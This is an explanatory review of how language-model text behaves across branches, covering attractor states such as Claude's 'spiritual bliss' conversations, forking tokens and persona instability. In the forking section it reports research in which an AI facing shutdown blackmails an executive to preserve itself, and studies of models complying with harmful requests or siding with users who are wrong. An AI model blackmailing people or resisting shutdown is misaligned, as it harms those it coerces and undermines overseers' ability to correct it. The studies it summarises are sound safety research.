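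Exact repetition is a separate case, because models tend to repeat text that is already in front of them. If the text in such a loop were edited, the model would usually repeat the edited words just as readily. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) cites an experiment in which a model repeatedly paraphrased its own output until it alternated between two versions. Those two versions would be an attractor if many different starting texts led to them. If each starting text led to its own pair, the results would have only the looping in common.

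The prompt may also invite the content. The base model davinci often ended the story about LaMDA's lawyer early too, so the story itself partly explains the early endings. Giving the edited text to a second model helps check for this, because an outcome that most models or human writers would choose is weak evidence about the model being tested.

### janus's edits to the bugs answer

janus ran the edits at temperature 0, so each edited text has a single continuation. The original reply from text-davinci-002 opened by saying that there is no one answer to the question, and closed by leaving it to the individual to decide whether to believe that bugs are real.

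The first edit changed "since there" to "since bugs" in the opening sentence. The model completed the new sentence sensibly and then closed with the same thought as the original, in a slightly different order. For the second edit, janus inserted a much odder idea, that people who call bugs real are naively taking shadows for substance. This time the last sentence matched the original word for word. janus found that after most small changes, the text departed from its template for as long as the edited sentence required and then returned to it.

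One of the later edits did move the model out of the original attractor. In its reply, the model never left the matter to the individual, and it even conceded that bugs are probably real. But the token probabilities stayed very high throughout, so the edit had only moved the model from one nearly fixed text to another.

These are good demonstrations, but not measurements. Both edits left the opening claim in place, and a writer who has just said that there is no one answer will naturally end by leaving the decision to the reader. The temperature was also 0, so there was no share of completions to count. janus reported no corresponding attractors in the base model, even at low temperatures, but did not show the same edits applied to davinci.

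Readers who tried the bare question had also found that the basin was limited to replies beginning with "There", so changing the first word was enough to avoid the template.

### Wedding parties and global attractors

A much stronger case is OpenAI's over-trained wedding-party model, which Paul Christiano described to janus. Its reward model scored text for positive sentiment, and whatever the prompt, the story ended up at a wedding party. Usually the plot led there in a reasonable way, but at least once the model broke off the story, inserted a section break and began an unrelated story about a wedding.

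With text-davinci-002, dissimilar prompts led to different attractors, such as a template for odd questions and a particular ending for the lawyer's story. These attractors are tied to a prompt or a family of prompts. janus called the wedding party attractor global because text from any prompt, or at least from a very wide range of them, ended up there. To tell the two kinds apart, the observer has to replace the whole prompt with unrelated ones, a larger change than the edits to the bugs prompt, and see whether the completions still end the same way.

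janus guessed that training against a reward model first creates many separate attractors, which merge into one as the training goes on. The section break suggested a prediction as well. If the model uses breaks to get free of earlier text, they should be more common where the story offers no short, plausible route to a wedding, and more common still after further training. As far as Christiano knew, OpenAI never followed this up.

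The story is second-hand and came without transcripts or counts. The prompts all came from a collection of fiction, so we don't know whether other requests, such as one for a recipe, would also have led to a wedding. It is still the plainest description of what a global attractor would look like. The model's outputs presumably ended in weddings because weddings had scored higher than anything else it had written about.

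### The "spiritual bliss" state in Claude Opus 4

Most people who now talk about attractors in language models are thinking of a different experiment. Anthropic reported it in May 2025 in the system card for Claude Opus 4, which describes the company's tests of the model. The researchers connected two copies of the model, gave them almost no instructions beyond phrases such as "You have complete freedom", and let them write to each other.

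In 90–100% of these conversations, the copies quickly began discussing consciousness or the nature of their own existence. They then thanked each other extravagantly and moved on to spiritual or poetic language. By turn 30, most were discussing cosmic unity or collective consciousness, often with Sanskrit words, strings of emoji or nearly blank messages. Anthropic called this a "spiritual bliss" attractor state and said it had emerged without intentional training for it.

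The word counts come from 200 conversations of 30 turns each. "Consciousness" appeared in all of them, 96 times on average, and "eternal" in all but one, 54 times on average. The average is less representative for the spiral emoji. It averaged 15 uses per conversation, but one conversation contained 2,725 of the roughly 3,000 uses, and only a sixth of the conversations contained any.

In the system card, the figure of 90–100% describes only the talk of consciousness, and for the spiritual stage Anthropic wrote "most". Later accounts, such as Ko and Geiping's, often apply the figure to the whole progression, and a forum post, *'Spiritual bliss' attractor state*, gives about 100%. Anthropic's Kyle Fish gave some support for the higher figure in Asterisk's interview *Claude Finds God*, where he recalled that basically all the conversations in an early batch had moved on to something like the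 blissful state.

The consciousness figure is also weak evidence of an attractor. Consciousness is an obvious subject for two AI systems that have nothing to do except talk to each other, and one of the published conversations opens with the question of what it is like to be an AI. Automated safety evaluations were a better test because Claude had a specific task or role, sometimes a harmful one. About 13% of those interactions reached the blissful state within 50 turns. One began with Claude planning a criminal network with dead drops and cryptocurrency, and ended in Buddhist phrases and single Chinese characters.

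These starting points had nothing to do with bliss, so the state does have a wide basin, but it was much harder to reach from them. If the chance of entering the state were the same at every turn, 13% in 50 turns would mean about 0.3% per turn. For half of the free conversations to enter it within 30 turns, the chance would have to be about 2.3% per turn, or eight times as high.

The blissful ending also depended partly on requiring the copies to keep writing past the point where they would otherwise have stopped. When Anthropic let them end the conversation, they did so after about seven turns. They still discussed consciousness and thanked each other, but they typically stopped before the spiritual stage.

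### Explanations of the bliss state

*The Claude Bliss Attractor* (Scott Alexander, 2025) gives the best-known explanation, starting with an example from image generation. Users asked ChatGPT to reproduce a photograph, then to reproduce the result, and so on for perhaps hundreds of rounds. The people in the pictures gradually turned into grotesque caricatures of Black people, regardless of who was in the original. Alexander suggests that the model had a very slight bias towards adding diversity. Nobody would notice the bias in a single picture, but each round started from the previous output, so the bias accumulated until the model could only take it further by exaggerating.

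Alexander thinks that two copies of Claude in conversation form the same kind of loop. Anthropic trained Claude to be warm, curious and open-minded, and the character that best fits is, in Alexander's words, "kind of a hippie". When Claude answers a single question about flatworm genetics, the answer shows no detectable trace of mysticism. But when every message responds to one that already leans slightly in that direction, the tendency grows. If each reply were 10% more effusive than the last, the thirtieth would be about 16 times as effusive as the first.

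This explains the later stages well, where the copies answer gratitude with more gratitude. It explains the beginning less well, because the copies started discussing consciousness almost at once. The bias towards that topic was already large in an open-ended conversation. Amplification also needs a limit, or the text would keep drifting. *‘Spiritual bliss’ attractor state* suggests that with each turn the messages might become simpler, more confident, more concerned with the conversation itself, or harder to contradict, until they can go no further. For example, a message like "Everything is one" could hardly be made simpler or harder to dispute.

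The same post considers two alternatives: the models might prefer the blissful state, or it might be a breakdown in which identical copies lose track of which is which. A commenter favoured the preference explanation because Claude had described such transcripts as joyous when Anthropic showed them to it. The post's author replied that calling a state joyous is different from steering towards it, and that Claude would probably say the same of many other states. In Anthropic's separate tests of which tasks Claude chooses, a guide to building a cheap water filter was one of the highest-rated, and the author asked why the copies did not design water filters if preference was driving their conversations.

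### Where later Claude models end up

Anthropic repeated the experiment on several generations of Claude for the system card of Claude Mythos Preview, published in April 2026. Each model had 200 conversations of 30 turns with a copy of itself, all starting from a version of "You may act freely in this open-ended context". The endings had changed a good deal.

| Model | Characteristic ending | Share of conversations |
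|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Affirmations in capitals, infinity signs, celebratory emoji | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Exchanges of single emoji | 57% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Exchanges of single emoji | 66% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Coherent but circular talk about being unable to finish | 55% |

The blissful ending no longer appeared in models from the 4.5 generation onwards. So it was a feature of particular models, and whatever general tendency lies behind these conversations does not have to end in mysticism.

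The topics changed as well. Consciousness was the main subject in 72% of Claude Sonnet 4's conversations and in fewer than 5% of Claude Mythos Preview's. But half of the Mythos Preview conversations were labeled as being about uncertainty, and these typically opened with one copy asking what the other's experience was like. Many readers would say such conversations are about consciousness, so although the drop is probably real, some of it depends on the labels.

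Another test in the same system card, in which Anthropic repeatedly sent Mythos Preview the word "hi", raises a similar difficulty. Each conversation produced a different story, including one about eleven animals at war with a villain named Lord Bye-ron. But many of the stories were serials that ran for dozens of turns, with a recurring cast and ceremonies at round numbers. The plots vary greatly, but the shared form may count as an attractor, so the observer has to decide which to compare before counting.

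Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, has no section on open-ended conversations between copies.

### Other companies' models and the OLMo checkpoints

In early 2026 a small research team extended the experiment to models from other companies. Two copies of each model held five 30-turn conversations, each with a different opening prompt. According to the team, the copies had only a standard system prompt telling them to be helpful assistants.

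The conversations ended differently depending on the model. Copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 designed frameworks and procedures and then issued numbered revisions of them, while copies of xAI's Grok drifted into word salad. Claude Opus 4.5 got stuck less than the others, though its copies also said goodbye and then went on exchanging empty messages. The endings were roughly consistent across the five prompts, but this shows less than it would if the prompts had differed more. All five were invitations to talk about anything at all ("No constraints. What would you like to explore?").

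The team also tried larger changes with GPT-5.2. When the opening prompt told the copies to talk about climbing, they began with styles and training, moved on to the unreliable grades in climbing gyms, and then started drafting short, optimised replies to use in an argument about grades. They finished by repeating "Grades are local" to each other. The drafting resembles GPT-5.2's usual behaviour. One reader pointed out that climbers complain about grades all the time, which makes the subject less surprising.

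Next, the team wrote nine rules that forbade frameworks, version numbers, structured documents and so on. The copies began with a natural conversation about feeling busy but unsatisfied. By turn 22, one copy was asking the other to pick two words from a menu so that it could prescribe a ten-minute task. This is the best evidence in the study for an attractor, because the behaviour returned despite instructions directly against it.

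With both the rules and the climbing topic in place, all three runs stayed on climbing. The team still saw GPT-5.2's habit in the detailed analysis of how a foot slips and what fails next. That interpretation seems too generous, because if careful talk about footholds counts as engineering, it is hard to think of a conversation that would count as an escape from the habit.

One reader raised a more basic doubt after noticing that the copies in the Claude Opus 4.5 transcripts seemed to know from the start that they were two AI systems. The reader suspected that the team had accidentally used another system prompt, which was in the code but supposedly switched off. The team answered the reader's other questions but left this one open. Their reply quoted a later exchange in which Claude mentioned that "the setup described it as a conversation between two AI instances". Claude could have made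 this up, but it is consistent with the reader's suspicion. A prompt like that would invite the copies to discuss their own nature, so their choice of topic would mean little, at least for Opus 4.5.

The same reader questioned a supposed attractor in which one copy said it had been human all along. That message began with a marker that normally opens the user's turn, so the model had probably written a user turn by mistake. The team had seen this only once.

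Another reader ran GPT-4o in the same way and got endless plans for consulting stakeholders. But when GPT-4o was paired with a mystical persona, the two exchanged solemn messages about stillness and silence, so whatever attractors GPT-4o had were evidently not global.

To see when such behaviour appears, the team used OLMo, a family of open models whose developers publish checkpoints, which are copies saved at successive points in training. The team again ran five conversations per checkpoint. The checkpoints came from two versions of the model, one trained to reason before answering and one not, so they don't form a single sequence.

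After 1,000 steps of supervised fine-tuning, the copies recited safety policies with longer and longer chains of postscripts. After 6,000 steps, all five conversations were stuck in exact repetition. Checkpoints from the next stage, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers, produced far more varied conversations, including a programming tutorial and a fantasy story whose plot kept advancing. Early in the final stage, reinforcement learning, the copies discussed physics, gene editing and the glow of the vampire squid. By step 2,300, four of the five conversations had shrunk to short meditative lines about listening and waiting.

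Much of this is looping, and the early checkpoints provide little evidence about attractors in janus's sense. The meditative endings are more interesting, but seeing them in four out of five cases is compatible with a true share anywhere between 28% and 99%. The team concluded that the finished OLMo models had no clear attractor, only varied topics and some farewells that never ended.

The team tentatively suggested that a long conversation takes a model so far from its training that it falls back on base-model habits, including repetition. Running OLMo's own base model would be the obvious way to check this. The explanation fits exact loops better than it fits GPT-5.2, whose procedures are nothing like typical base-model text. One reader measured repetition by compressing the transcripts, since repeated text compresses well. Transcripts from Arcee AI's Trinity Large shrank by a factor of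 57 and GPT-5.2's by only 11, although GPT-5.2 had one of the most recognisable endings.

### Model-specific endpoints and their pull on other models

Ko and Geiping used starting points that differed from one another. They had pairs of models debate 20 controversial topics, usually for 20 turns, with one side assigned to support a statement and the other to oppose it. They turned each message into an embedding and subtracted the average for its topic, so that the result mostly reflected how a model argued rather than the topic. When a model debated a copy of itself, the conversations began close to those of other models and then moved towards a region of their own. The same pattern appeared when both copies had the neutral role of "discussant", and when the researchers repeated some of the debates with three random seeds.

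One of their statistics is weaker than they suggest. For each model A, they took the nearest other model, B, and computed

S(A) = d²(A, B) / W(A)

Here d²(A, B) is the average squared distance between A's final messages and B's, and W(A) is the average squared distance of A's final messages from their own centre. Ko and Geiping treat any score above 1 as a sign that the model has a region to itself, and all eight models they scored were above 1. But d²(A, B) always equals W(A) + W(B) + D², where D is the distance between the two centres. Therefore

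S(A) = 1 + (W(B) + D²) / W(A)

which can't be less than 1. Two batches of messages from the same model would score about 2. Gemini Flash, at 4.08, is well above that. Claude Opus, GPT-4.1 nano, Grok 4.1 and Nemotron scored between 1.50 and 1.84, so for these four the score is no evidence of a separate region, and the case rests on the plotted paths and the repeated runs.

Ko and Geiping then paired different models and measured how far each moved from its usual endpoint towards its partner's. A value of 0 means no net movement in that direction, and 1 means the model moved the full distance between the two endpoints. GPT-4.1 nano averaged 0.67 and Claude Haiku 0.27, the lowest of any model. On average, the two final messages were 24% closer together than the models' usual endpoints. Some pairs hardly converged, and Grok and Gemini Flash ended slightly further apart. The models also moved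 in directions unrelated to their partner, and for every model this movement was larger on average than the movement towards the partner's endpoint.

Part of the apparent pull could be noise. A model's usual endpoint on a topic is estimated from very few runs. If that estimate is unusual, a new run will tend to end closer to the middle, which is often closer to the partner as well. A model whose endings vary a lot would then seem easily influenced even if its partner had no effect.

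The transcripts give better support. Ko and Geiping had another model score each message for traits such as flattery and commentary on the conversation itself. Claude Haiku scored 0.33 for such commentary, compared with 0.12 for Qwen 3.5, and other models produced more of it when Haiku was their partner. The same tendency appeared in Anthropic's free conversations, where Claude Haiku 4.5 made the conversation itself the subject half the time, even though those conversations began with an open invitation and Ko and Geiping's began with an assigned debate.

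### Whether the two uses of the word name one thing

Bricknell (2026), in *Mapping LLM attractor states*, gave DeepSeek-V3 1,000 long conversations and asked it after each one to describe which part of it felt most alive. The answers fell into five clusters, which Bricknell tentatively called attractors. A commenter objected that the strange question might have created the clusters, and suggested asking a very different one. The text of a conversation predicted the cluster moderately well, but nobody changed a conversation to see whether the answer returned to the same cluster, so the results don't show that different texts converge.

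Conversations between copies show where long texts go if nobody intervenes. janus's edits were meant to show whether texts become similar again after being made different. One result doesn't imply the other. The bugs template persisted through several edits, but the reply was only a few sentences long, and it isn't known what text-davinci-002 would have written over 30 turns. Two copies of Claude might spend 30 turns on consciousness merely because the first message raised it and each reply stayed on the subject, like model A with its stories about the sea.

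The evidence connecting attractors to janus's test comes from experiments in which researchers changed the beginning of a conversation. Safety evaluations still ended in bliss, GPT-5.2 returned to procedures despite the rules, and Haiku's commentary appeared in assigned debates. A closer equivalent of janus's test would be to stop a conversation between copies of a model at turn 10, replace the latest message with a question about, say, income tax, and sample twenty continuations up to turn 30. Repeating this at turn 20 would show whether the text becomes harder to divert as it goes on.

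## How a single token can change the outcome

A forking token is one whose replacement by a likely alternative changes the outcome distribution of the rest of the text. It is the opposite of an attractor, which brings different texts to the same outcome. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a story that opens with "Billy woke up in a", where "hotel" and "spaceship" would lead to very different stories. The alternative has to be likely because forcing in a word like "coconut" would change the outcome of almost any text, and we would learn little from that about what the model does without intervention.

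Neither a single reply nor a large batch of full replies is enough to locate a fork. Bigelow's team asked GPT-3.5 a question that required it to identify an actress from her date of birth. At the end of its most probable reply, the model gave nearly 100% probability to the wrong answer, Mia Sara. But when the researchers sampled 300 full replies from the start, the most common answer was the correct one, Robin Tunney, at roughly 40%. The probabilities had therefore changed somewhere along the most probable reply, and the researchers had to restart it at every token to find out where.

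### Forking Paths Analysis

The researchers' procedure, Forking Paths Analysis, begins with one reply, the base path, in which the model always takes its most probable token. At each position in the base path, the researchers list up to ten possible tokens with a probability of at least 5%. For each token, they append it to the text before that position and sample 30 continuations. A second model, Gemini Flash, then extracts the final answer from each continuation.

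The outcome distribution at position t is an average over the possible tokens, weighted by their probabilities:

oₜ(a) = Σ_w p(w | text before t) × oₜ,w(a)

Here oₜ,w(a) is the share of continuations after token w that end in answer a. Suppose a reply about the British head of state has reached the words "The current year is". The next token is "2021" with probability 0.6 or "2024" with probability 0.4. King Charles is the answer in 10% of continuations after "2021" and 95% of continuations after "2024". Before the next token is sampled, the share for King Charles is therefore 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.95, or 44%. If the model writes "2021", the share falls to 10%.

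The paper's version also weights each of the 30 continuations by its own probability. Taken literally, this counts likely continuations twice, since sampling already makes them appear more often. The probabilities of long texts can differ by many orders of magnitude, so one or two of the 30 continuations could determine the result.

Plotting the outcome distribution along the reply gives one curve per answer. To look for sudden changes, the researchers reduce these to a single curve, which measures how far each distribution is from the one at the start, and fit straight segments to it. They report a change point if having at least one break is nine times as probable as having none. The reduction loses some information. For example, if the distribution starts evenly split among three answers, moves entirely to the first and then entirely to the second, its distance from the start is the same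 before and after the switch.

Their other test asks how likely the model is to get through the whole reply without taking a token that would have changed the outcome. At each position they add up the probabilities of the alternatives whose outcome distribution is far from that of the base path's own token. This sum is the hazard, h(t), and the survival rate of a reply with T tokens is

S(T) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(T))

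(The paper prints the subtraction outside the product, which would make survival rise along the reply, but survival falls in its plotted curves, as it does under this version.) The researchers chose a distance of 0.6 as "far", which with two possible answers means a shift of at least 42 percentage points. Small hazards accumulate, so if 30 tokens in a reply each have a hazard of 5%, the survival rate is 21%.

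### What GPT-3.5's replies looked like

The researchers applied both tests to gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, on about 30 items from most of seven tasks.

| Task | What the model has to do | Items with a change point | Mean survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinFlip | Say whether a coin is still heads up | 0% | 20% |
| LastLetter | Join the last letters of four names | 63% | 30% |
| AQuA | Answer multiple-choice maths problems | 30% | 33% |
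| GSM8k | Solve maths word problems | 27% | 18% |
| MMLU | Answer multiple-choice exam questions | 43% | 13% |
| HotpotQA | Answer questions that combine several facts | 32% | 26% |
| StoryCloze | Write a story with one of two set endings | 7% | 27% |

For the HotpotQA question about the actress, the outcome distribution stayed steady for 33 tokens, with Robin Tunney as the most likely answer. At token 34, the model began to name an American actress born on 19 June 1972 and chose "Mia", although Mia Sara was born on 19 June 1967. From that token on, nearly every continuation gave her as the answer, whereas continuations that began with "Robin" had completely different outcomes.

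Many change points were less dramatic. In LastLetter, the distribution often stayed uncertain until the model spelled out its answer, so the change point was the answer itself. In one MMLU physics question, the change point also came at the answer. The equation in the model's reply worked out to 8.9, which was correct, but the model then wrote 9.8. The token "9" had a probability of 54% and "8" had 29%.

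The forks that attracted the most attention were at tokens with no obvious bearing on the answer. In one GSM8k problem about electricity costs, both change points were opening brackets that introduced an optional remark. If the model opened a bracket after "weekly consumption", its most common final answer was $3,528. If it wrote "by" instead, the most common answer was $504. Since $3,528 is seven times $504, the bracket may have led the model to multiply by the days of the week one time too many. Both answers were wrong, and the correct one, 21, had been the most probable at the start but disappeared partway through.

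Loom users had long restarted stories from points where they thought the plot might turn. Bigelow's team, who cite janus's 2021 post about Loom when they compare text generation to a branching tree, extended this by searching every position, whether or not it looked interesting. The search used about a million tokens and cost around $2 per reply. The number of change points stayed much the same with only 10 to 20 continuations per token, so half the budget would have been enough.

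With 30 items, the 43% for MMLU is compatible with a true rate from 25% to 63%. The survival rates are harder to interpret. On CoinFlip, GPT-3.5's final answer was practically certain from the first token, yet mean survival was 20%. Either a typical reply has about thirty places where an alternative token with a 5% probability changes the answer, or some of the apparent changes are errors in estimates from 30 continuations. Such errors mostly lower the measured survival rate. Across items, the survival rate and the number of change points were uncorrelated. The researchers took this to mean that the two tests detect different forks, but noise in either test would also produce this result.

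Stories had a change point in only 7% of items, although Loom users report the most branching in fiction. The task explains much of this. The model received the first sentence and had to write exactly five, ending with one of two sentences supplied by the researchers. They recorded only which ending the model used, so a story could move from a hotel to a spaceship without counting as a fork. The researchers also noticed that the outcome drifted gradually more often in stories than in any other task, which a search for sudden breaks would miss.

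### How far one token can move the outcome

Before the model draws a token, the share of continuations that end in a given answer is the average of the shares after each possible token. This puts a limit on forks. If the token that comes next had probability p, then

share before = p × share after + (1 − p) × share after the other tokens

and so

share after − share before = (1 − p) × (share after − share after the other tokens)

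The last bracket can't exceed 1 in size, so a token can move the outcome by at most 1 − p. A token with a probability of 54%, like the "9" in the physics question, can move it by up to 46 percentage points, while a token with a probability of 99% can move it by at most 1 point.

Bigelow's team wondered whether forks were just improbable tokens that sent the model off course. They found almost no correlation between a token's probability and its chance of being a change point, and many of the strongest change points fell on highly probable tokens. Where the chosen token had a probability above 95%, every alternative fell below the 5% needed for inclusion, so there were no other branches to compare at that position. Any change point there must come from sampling error, the extra weighting, or a real fork a few tokens away.

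So a large fork requires uncertainty about the next token, but uncertainty alone isn't enough. This has caused some confusion because *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025) uses "forking tokens" for any token drawn from a high-entropy distribution. In the reasoning text it examined, more than half the tokens had an entropy below 0.01 and only a fifth had more than 0.672. Words like "wait", "however" and "because" were common among the high-entropy tokens. The text could turn at these words, but the outcome may not depend on them. *Reasoning Pattern Matters* (2025) gives the example of a model choosing between "company" and "company's", where the entropy is high but the answer is the same either way. Its method samples continuations from the alternatives and checks whether they differ, much as Forking Paths Analysis does.

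### Which forks survive more sampling

If the true share of an answer is 50%, an estimate from 30 continuations has a standard error of 9 percentage points. Estimates at adjacent positions will therefore often differ by 10 points or more even when the true share has not changed. *Forking Fast* (Bigelow, Zur and colleagues, 2026) examines how much of the jaggedness in such curves is real. An autonomous research agent called Silico did the research and drafted the paper under human direction. The experiments used Llama-3-8B-Instruct and a reasoning version of Llama 8B that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of its larger model R1.

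For two questions, the researchers drew 1,000 continuations for every likely token at every position. Most of the fluctuation disappeared, leaving long stretches where the outcome distribution was flat or drifted slowly, separated by a few sharp changes. The error shrank with the square root of the number of samples, as expected if it came from sampling alone. They then ran 100 exam questions from a small version of MMLU with 200 continuations per alternative, going token by token for the ordinary model and sentence by sentence for the reasoning model, and found sharp forks in both.

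The 2026 paper also describes an estimate that needs fewer samples. Most neighbouring positions have almost the same outcome distribution, so a program can find where the distribution likely changes and average the samples between those points. With 30 continuations at every fourth token, this smoothing was about as accurate as taking 3.3 times as many samples without it. But most of the improvement came where the distribution barely changed. For the largest forks, where at least 20% of the probability moved, the smoothed estimate was slightly worse than the raw one. Sampling only every sixteenth token effectively missed the forks.

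Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Cliff Tokens*, looked for single tokens that lead to a wrong answer. They had seven models, with up to 8 billion parameters, solve maths problems, and sampled 64 continuations after every token. They call a token a "cliff" if the share of correct answers falls by more than 10 percentage points plus a margin for sampling error, a total of 18 to 24 points in practice. In one reply, Llama-3.1-8B was factorising 1,092 and wrote a 7 where it needed a 3, after which the continuations went from mostly correct to mostly wrong.

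The 1,610 replies contained 709 cliffs. To check them, the researchers took the first cliff in each failed reply and sampled new continuations from just before and just after it. For Llama-3.1-8B on primary-school problems, 60% of the continuations that started before the cliff token were correct, compared with 23% of those that started after it. The check needed new samples because drops chosen for their size will always look large when measured on the same data.

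About a third of the replies that contained a cliff still reached the correct answer. In one of these, from Qwen3-4B, the share of correct continuations fell from 69% to 34% at one token and from 44% to 16% at another. It then rose to 80% after the model wrote "But wait" and rechecked its arithmetic.

Some of the 709 cliffs can't be real. For Qwen3-8B, 48% were at tokens the model gave more than 99% probability. By the limit above, such a token can't reduce the share of correct answers by more than one point, let alone 18, if the continuations came from the same distribution. Chance alone can produce these cases. Where the true share stays near 50%, about 3 positions in 1,000 will cross the threshold by chance, or nearly one in a 300-token reply.

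Ko and colleagues found that near-certain cliffs made up a larger share of all cliffs in bigger models, and concluded that bigger models fail less through unlucky draws and more through fixed errors. But bigger models may instead have fewer real cliffs, which would make false alarms a larger share of the count. Training the models to avoid cliff tokens helped least when those tokens were near-certain, which fits either explanation. A stricter threshold removes most of the false alarms, but the count depends heavily on which threshold the researchers choose. Raising the base from 10 points to 20 left 202 cliffs, and raising it to 40 left 80. The work took 4,047 hours on A100 GPUs.

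### Forks in reasoning text

Reasoning models write thousands of tokens before they answer, so researchers usually resample at the start of each sentence rather than at every token. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) took 20 solutions, averaging 144 sentences each, from a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model and drew 100 continuations at each sentence. They judged a sentence's influence by comparing the continuations that contained it with those in which the model wrote something with a different meaning in its place.

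One problem was to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first multiplied five digits by four bits each to get 20. Expected accuracy declined over sentences 6 to 12. Sentence 13 introduced a plan to convert the number to decimal, and expected accuracy rose steeply because the conversion leads to the correct answer, 19. An older technique, which interrupts the model after each sentence and forces an immediate answer, did not detect this rise. The model had not yet done the conversion at sentence 13, so its immediate answer was still wrong.

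Across the 20 solutions, sentences that set out a plan or expressed doubt about earlier work had more influence than sentences that did the calculations. The calculations were necessary, but the model would usually have done them once it had the plan. The researchers had chosen problems that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time, so we can't infer from the results how common such turns are in ordinary use.

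Kortukov, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering*, studied choices such as whether to comply with a harmful request or side with a user who is in the wrong. Depending on the model and the test, between 23% and 88% of prompts gave mixed results in ten samples. In their most striking example, two replies to the same prompt had first sentences that began "Okay, so I need to" and "Alright, so I need to". The model went on to comply 70% of the time after the first sentence and 40% after the second. The difference may well be real, but ten continuations of each sentence aren't enough to tell. If the true rate were the same after both, a gap at least this wide would still turn up about a quarter of the time.

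Removing a sentence once may not remove its content, because the model can generate the same idea later. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) therefore resampled repeatedly until an idea stayed out of the text. They tested this on a scenario in which an AI system about to be shut down can blackmail an executive. Sentences about self-preservation disappeared after one to four attempts, and removing them made almost no difference to whether the model blackmailed the executive. Sentences containing plans for the blackmail reappeared more persistently and had a larger effect on the outcome.

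In the same study, inserting handwritten sentences of doubt or moral concern into the reasoning hardly changed the rate of blackmail. When the researchers instead sampled until the model itself produced a sentence with that meaning, the effect was much larger, and in some cases blackmail stopped entirely. Models often ignored or quickly overrode text they would not have written. This matters for janus's edits to the bugs answer, because a reply that returns to its template after a strange handwritten edit may do so only because the edit was strange.

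Macar and colleagues also found outcomes that changed without any fork. They gave a reasoning model exam questions with a hint, such as a remark that a professor favours answer B, and collected reasoning that ended in the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then moved the first few sentences of this reasoning to a prompt without the hint, sampled 100 continuations, and repeated this with more and more sentences. The share of hinted answers usually rose gradually over the whole text. The hint had affected many small choices, including how often the model stopped to reconsider, and "Wait" appeared 30% less often. Searching such a text for one decisive sentence would therefore fail, even though the outcome changes greatly between its start and end.

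### Finding forks without sampling everywhere

*Fork-Think with Confidence* (Al-Khalili, Hakim and colleagues, 2026) tests a way to choose a branching point from a single pass. The program generates up to 2,048 tokens of a reply, picks the position where the model was least confident, and samples 32 continuations from there. (The printed formula for confidence is lowest where the model is most certain, so it presumably lacks a minus sign.) A majority vote among these continuations was usually about as accurate as a vote among 32 full replies, and used 3% to 30% fewer tokens. On graduate-level science questions, it was 2.8 points more accurate for one model and 4.8 points less accurate for another. The method is a reasonable way to reduce the number of tokens sampled, but it has not been shown to find forks, because the comparison measures the accuracy of the vote and not whether the outcome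 changed at the chosen token.

Kortukov and colleagues instead trained a simple classifier that used the model's internal activations at the end of each sentence to predict how the reply would turn out. It identified the more likely behaviour 64% to 91% of the time. Its probability estimates were typically off by 10 to 20 percentage points when the model wrote freely and by 20 to 30 on multiple-choice questions, so it could follow a reply's general direction but would miss many forks of the size described here. It also requires resampled continuations for training and access to the model's weights.

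## Persona instability across branches

A text's persona is the character it presents, including that character's traits and claims about itself. The persona can change from one branch to another. A base model continuing a diary entry may make the diarist a nurse on one branch and a retired sailor on the next. A chatbot may describe itself as an AI on nine branches and mention its childhood on the tenth. Observers who compare branches often report that a model's persona is unstable, and they may mean any of four things by this.

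### Four kinds of variation

Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether it gets lonely and samples ten replies to exactly the same text. If seven replies deny having feelings and three describe a quiet evening at home, the persona differs between sibling branches. If the chatbot denies having feelings at the start of one conversation and describes an evening at home forty messages later, the persona has drifted. If "Do you get lonely?" usually produces the denial and "Are you ever lonely?" usually produces the description of an evening at home, the model is sensitive to wording. If the model rates the statement "I often feel lonely" as 2 out of 5 on one run and 3 on the next, the change may only be noise in a questionnaire answer, with no difference in character that a reader would notice in its prose.

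| Kind of variation | What stays the same | What branching can detect |
|---|---|---|
| Different personas in sibling branches | All the preceding text | The variation itself, and the share of each persona |
| Drift in a long conversation | The model and the opening | Whether other runs drift too, and from which turn |
| Sensitivity to wording | The meaning of the prompt | Nothing from one prompt, but a difference if each wording gets its own batch |
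| Noise in questionnaire answers | The question and the scale | The size of the noise, but not whether the score means anything |

A user who has seen one reply to each wording can't tell whether a difference between them comes from the wording or from chance. Ten replies to each may not be enough either. If each wording had a 50% chance of producing the denial, the two batches would still differ by four or more denials about 12% of the time.

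### Why a base model's branches have different speakers

Because a short prompt leaves its author open, the probability of a continuation is an average over all the speakers who might have written the prompt:

P(continuation | prompt) = Σ_c P(c | prompt) × P(continuation | prompt, c)

Each sampled word makes some speakers, in some situations, more likely and others less. Suppose that 10% of the people who might write "My job is to" are priests, that a priest continues with "guide" 20% of the time, and that everyone else does so 2% of the time. After the word "guide", the chance that the speaker is a priest is 0.020 / (0.020 + 0.018), or 53%. On a branch that continues with "repair", that chance is close to zero. After about a paragraph, each branch has a fairly definite speaker, and the speakers differ between branches.

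In *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) call the spread of characters that still fit the text a "superposition". They take no position on whether the model contains anything like a list of characters. The formula describes the model's output regardless of how the model works internally.

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had the base versions of two open models, Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B, complete openings such as "My job is to" and "I would describe myself as". They drew 400 completions for each setting they tested. The speakers in these completions included therapists, consultants and people with a religious calling. The completions varied so much that the researchers needed another model to summarise each in a few words before they could settle on eight to ten labels.

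A branch may also have no persona. Post-training makes one speaker, the helpful assistant, far more probable, but mainly in text laid out as a chat. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.6 the line "Please write me a poem about cats" without the usual chat formatting. The model treated it as part of a programmer's notebook file and wrote the rest of the file. Even inside a chat, Claude Opus 4.5 once answered a message containing only "{prompt}" by continuing a Python script.

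### Twenty questions without an object

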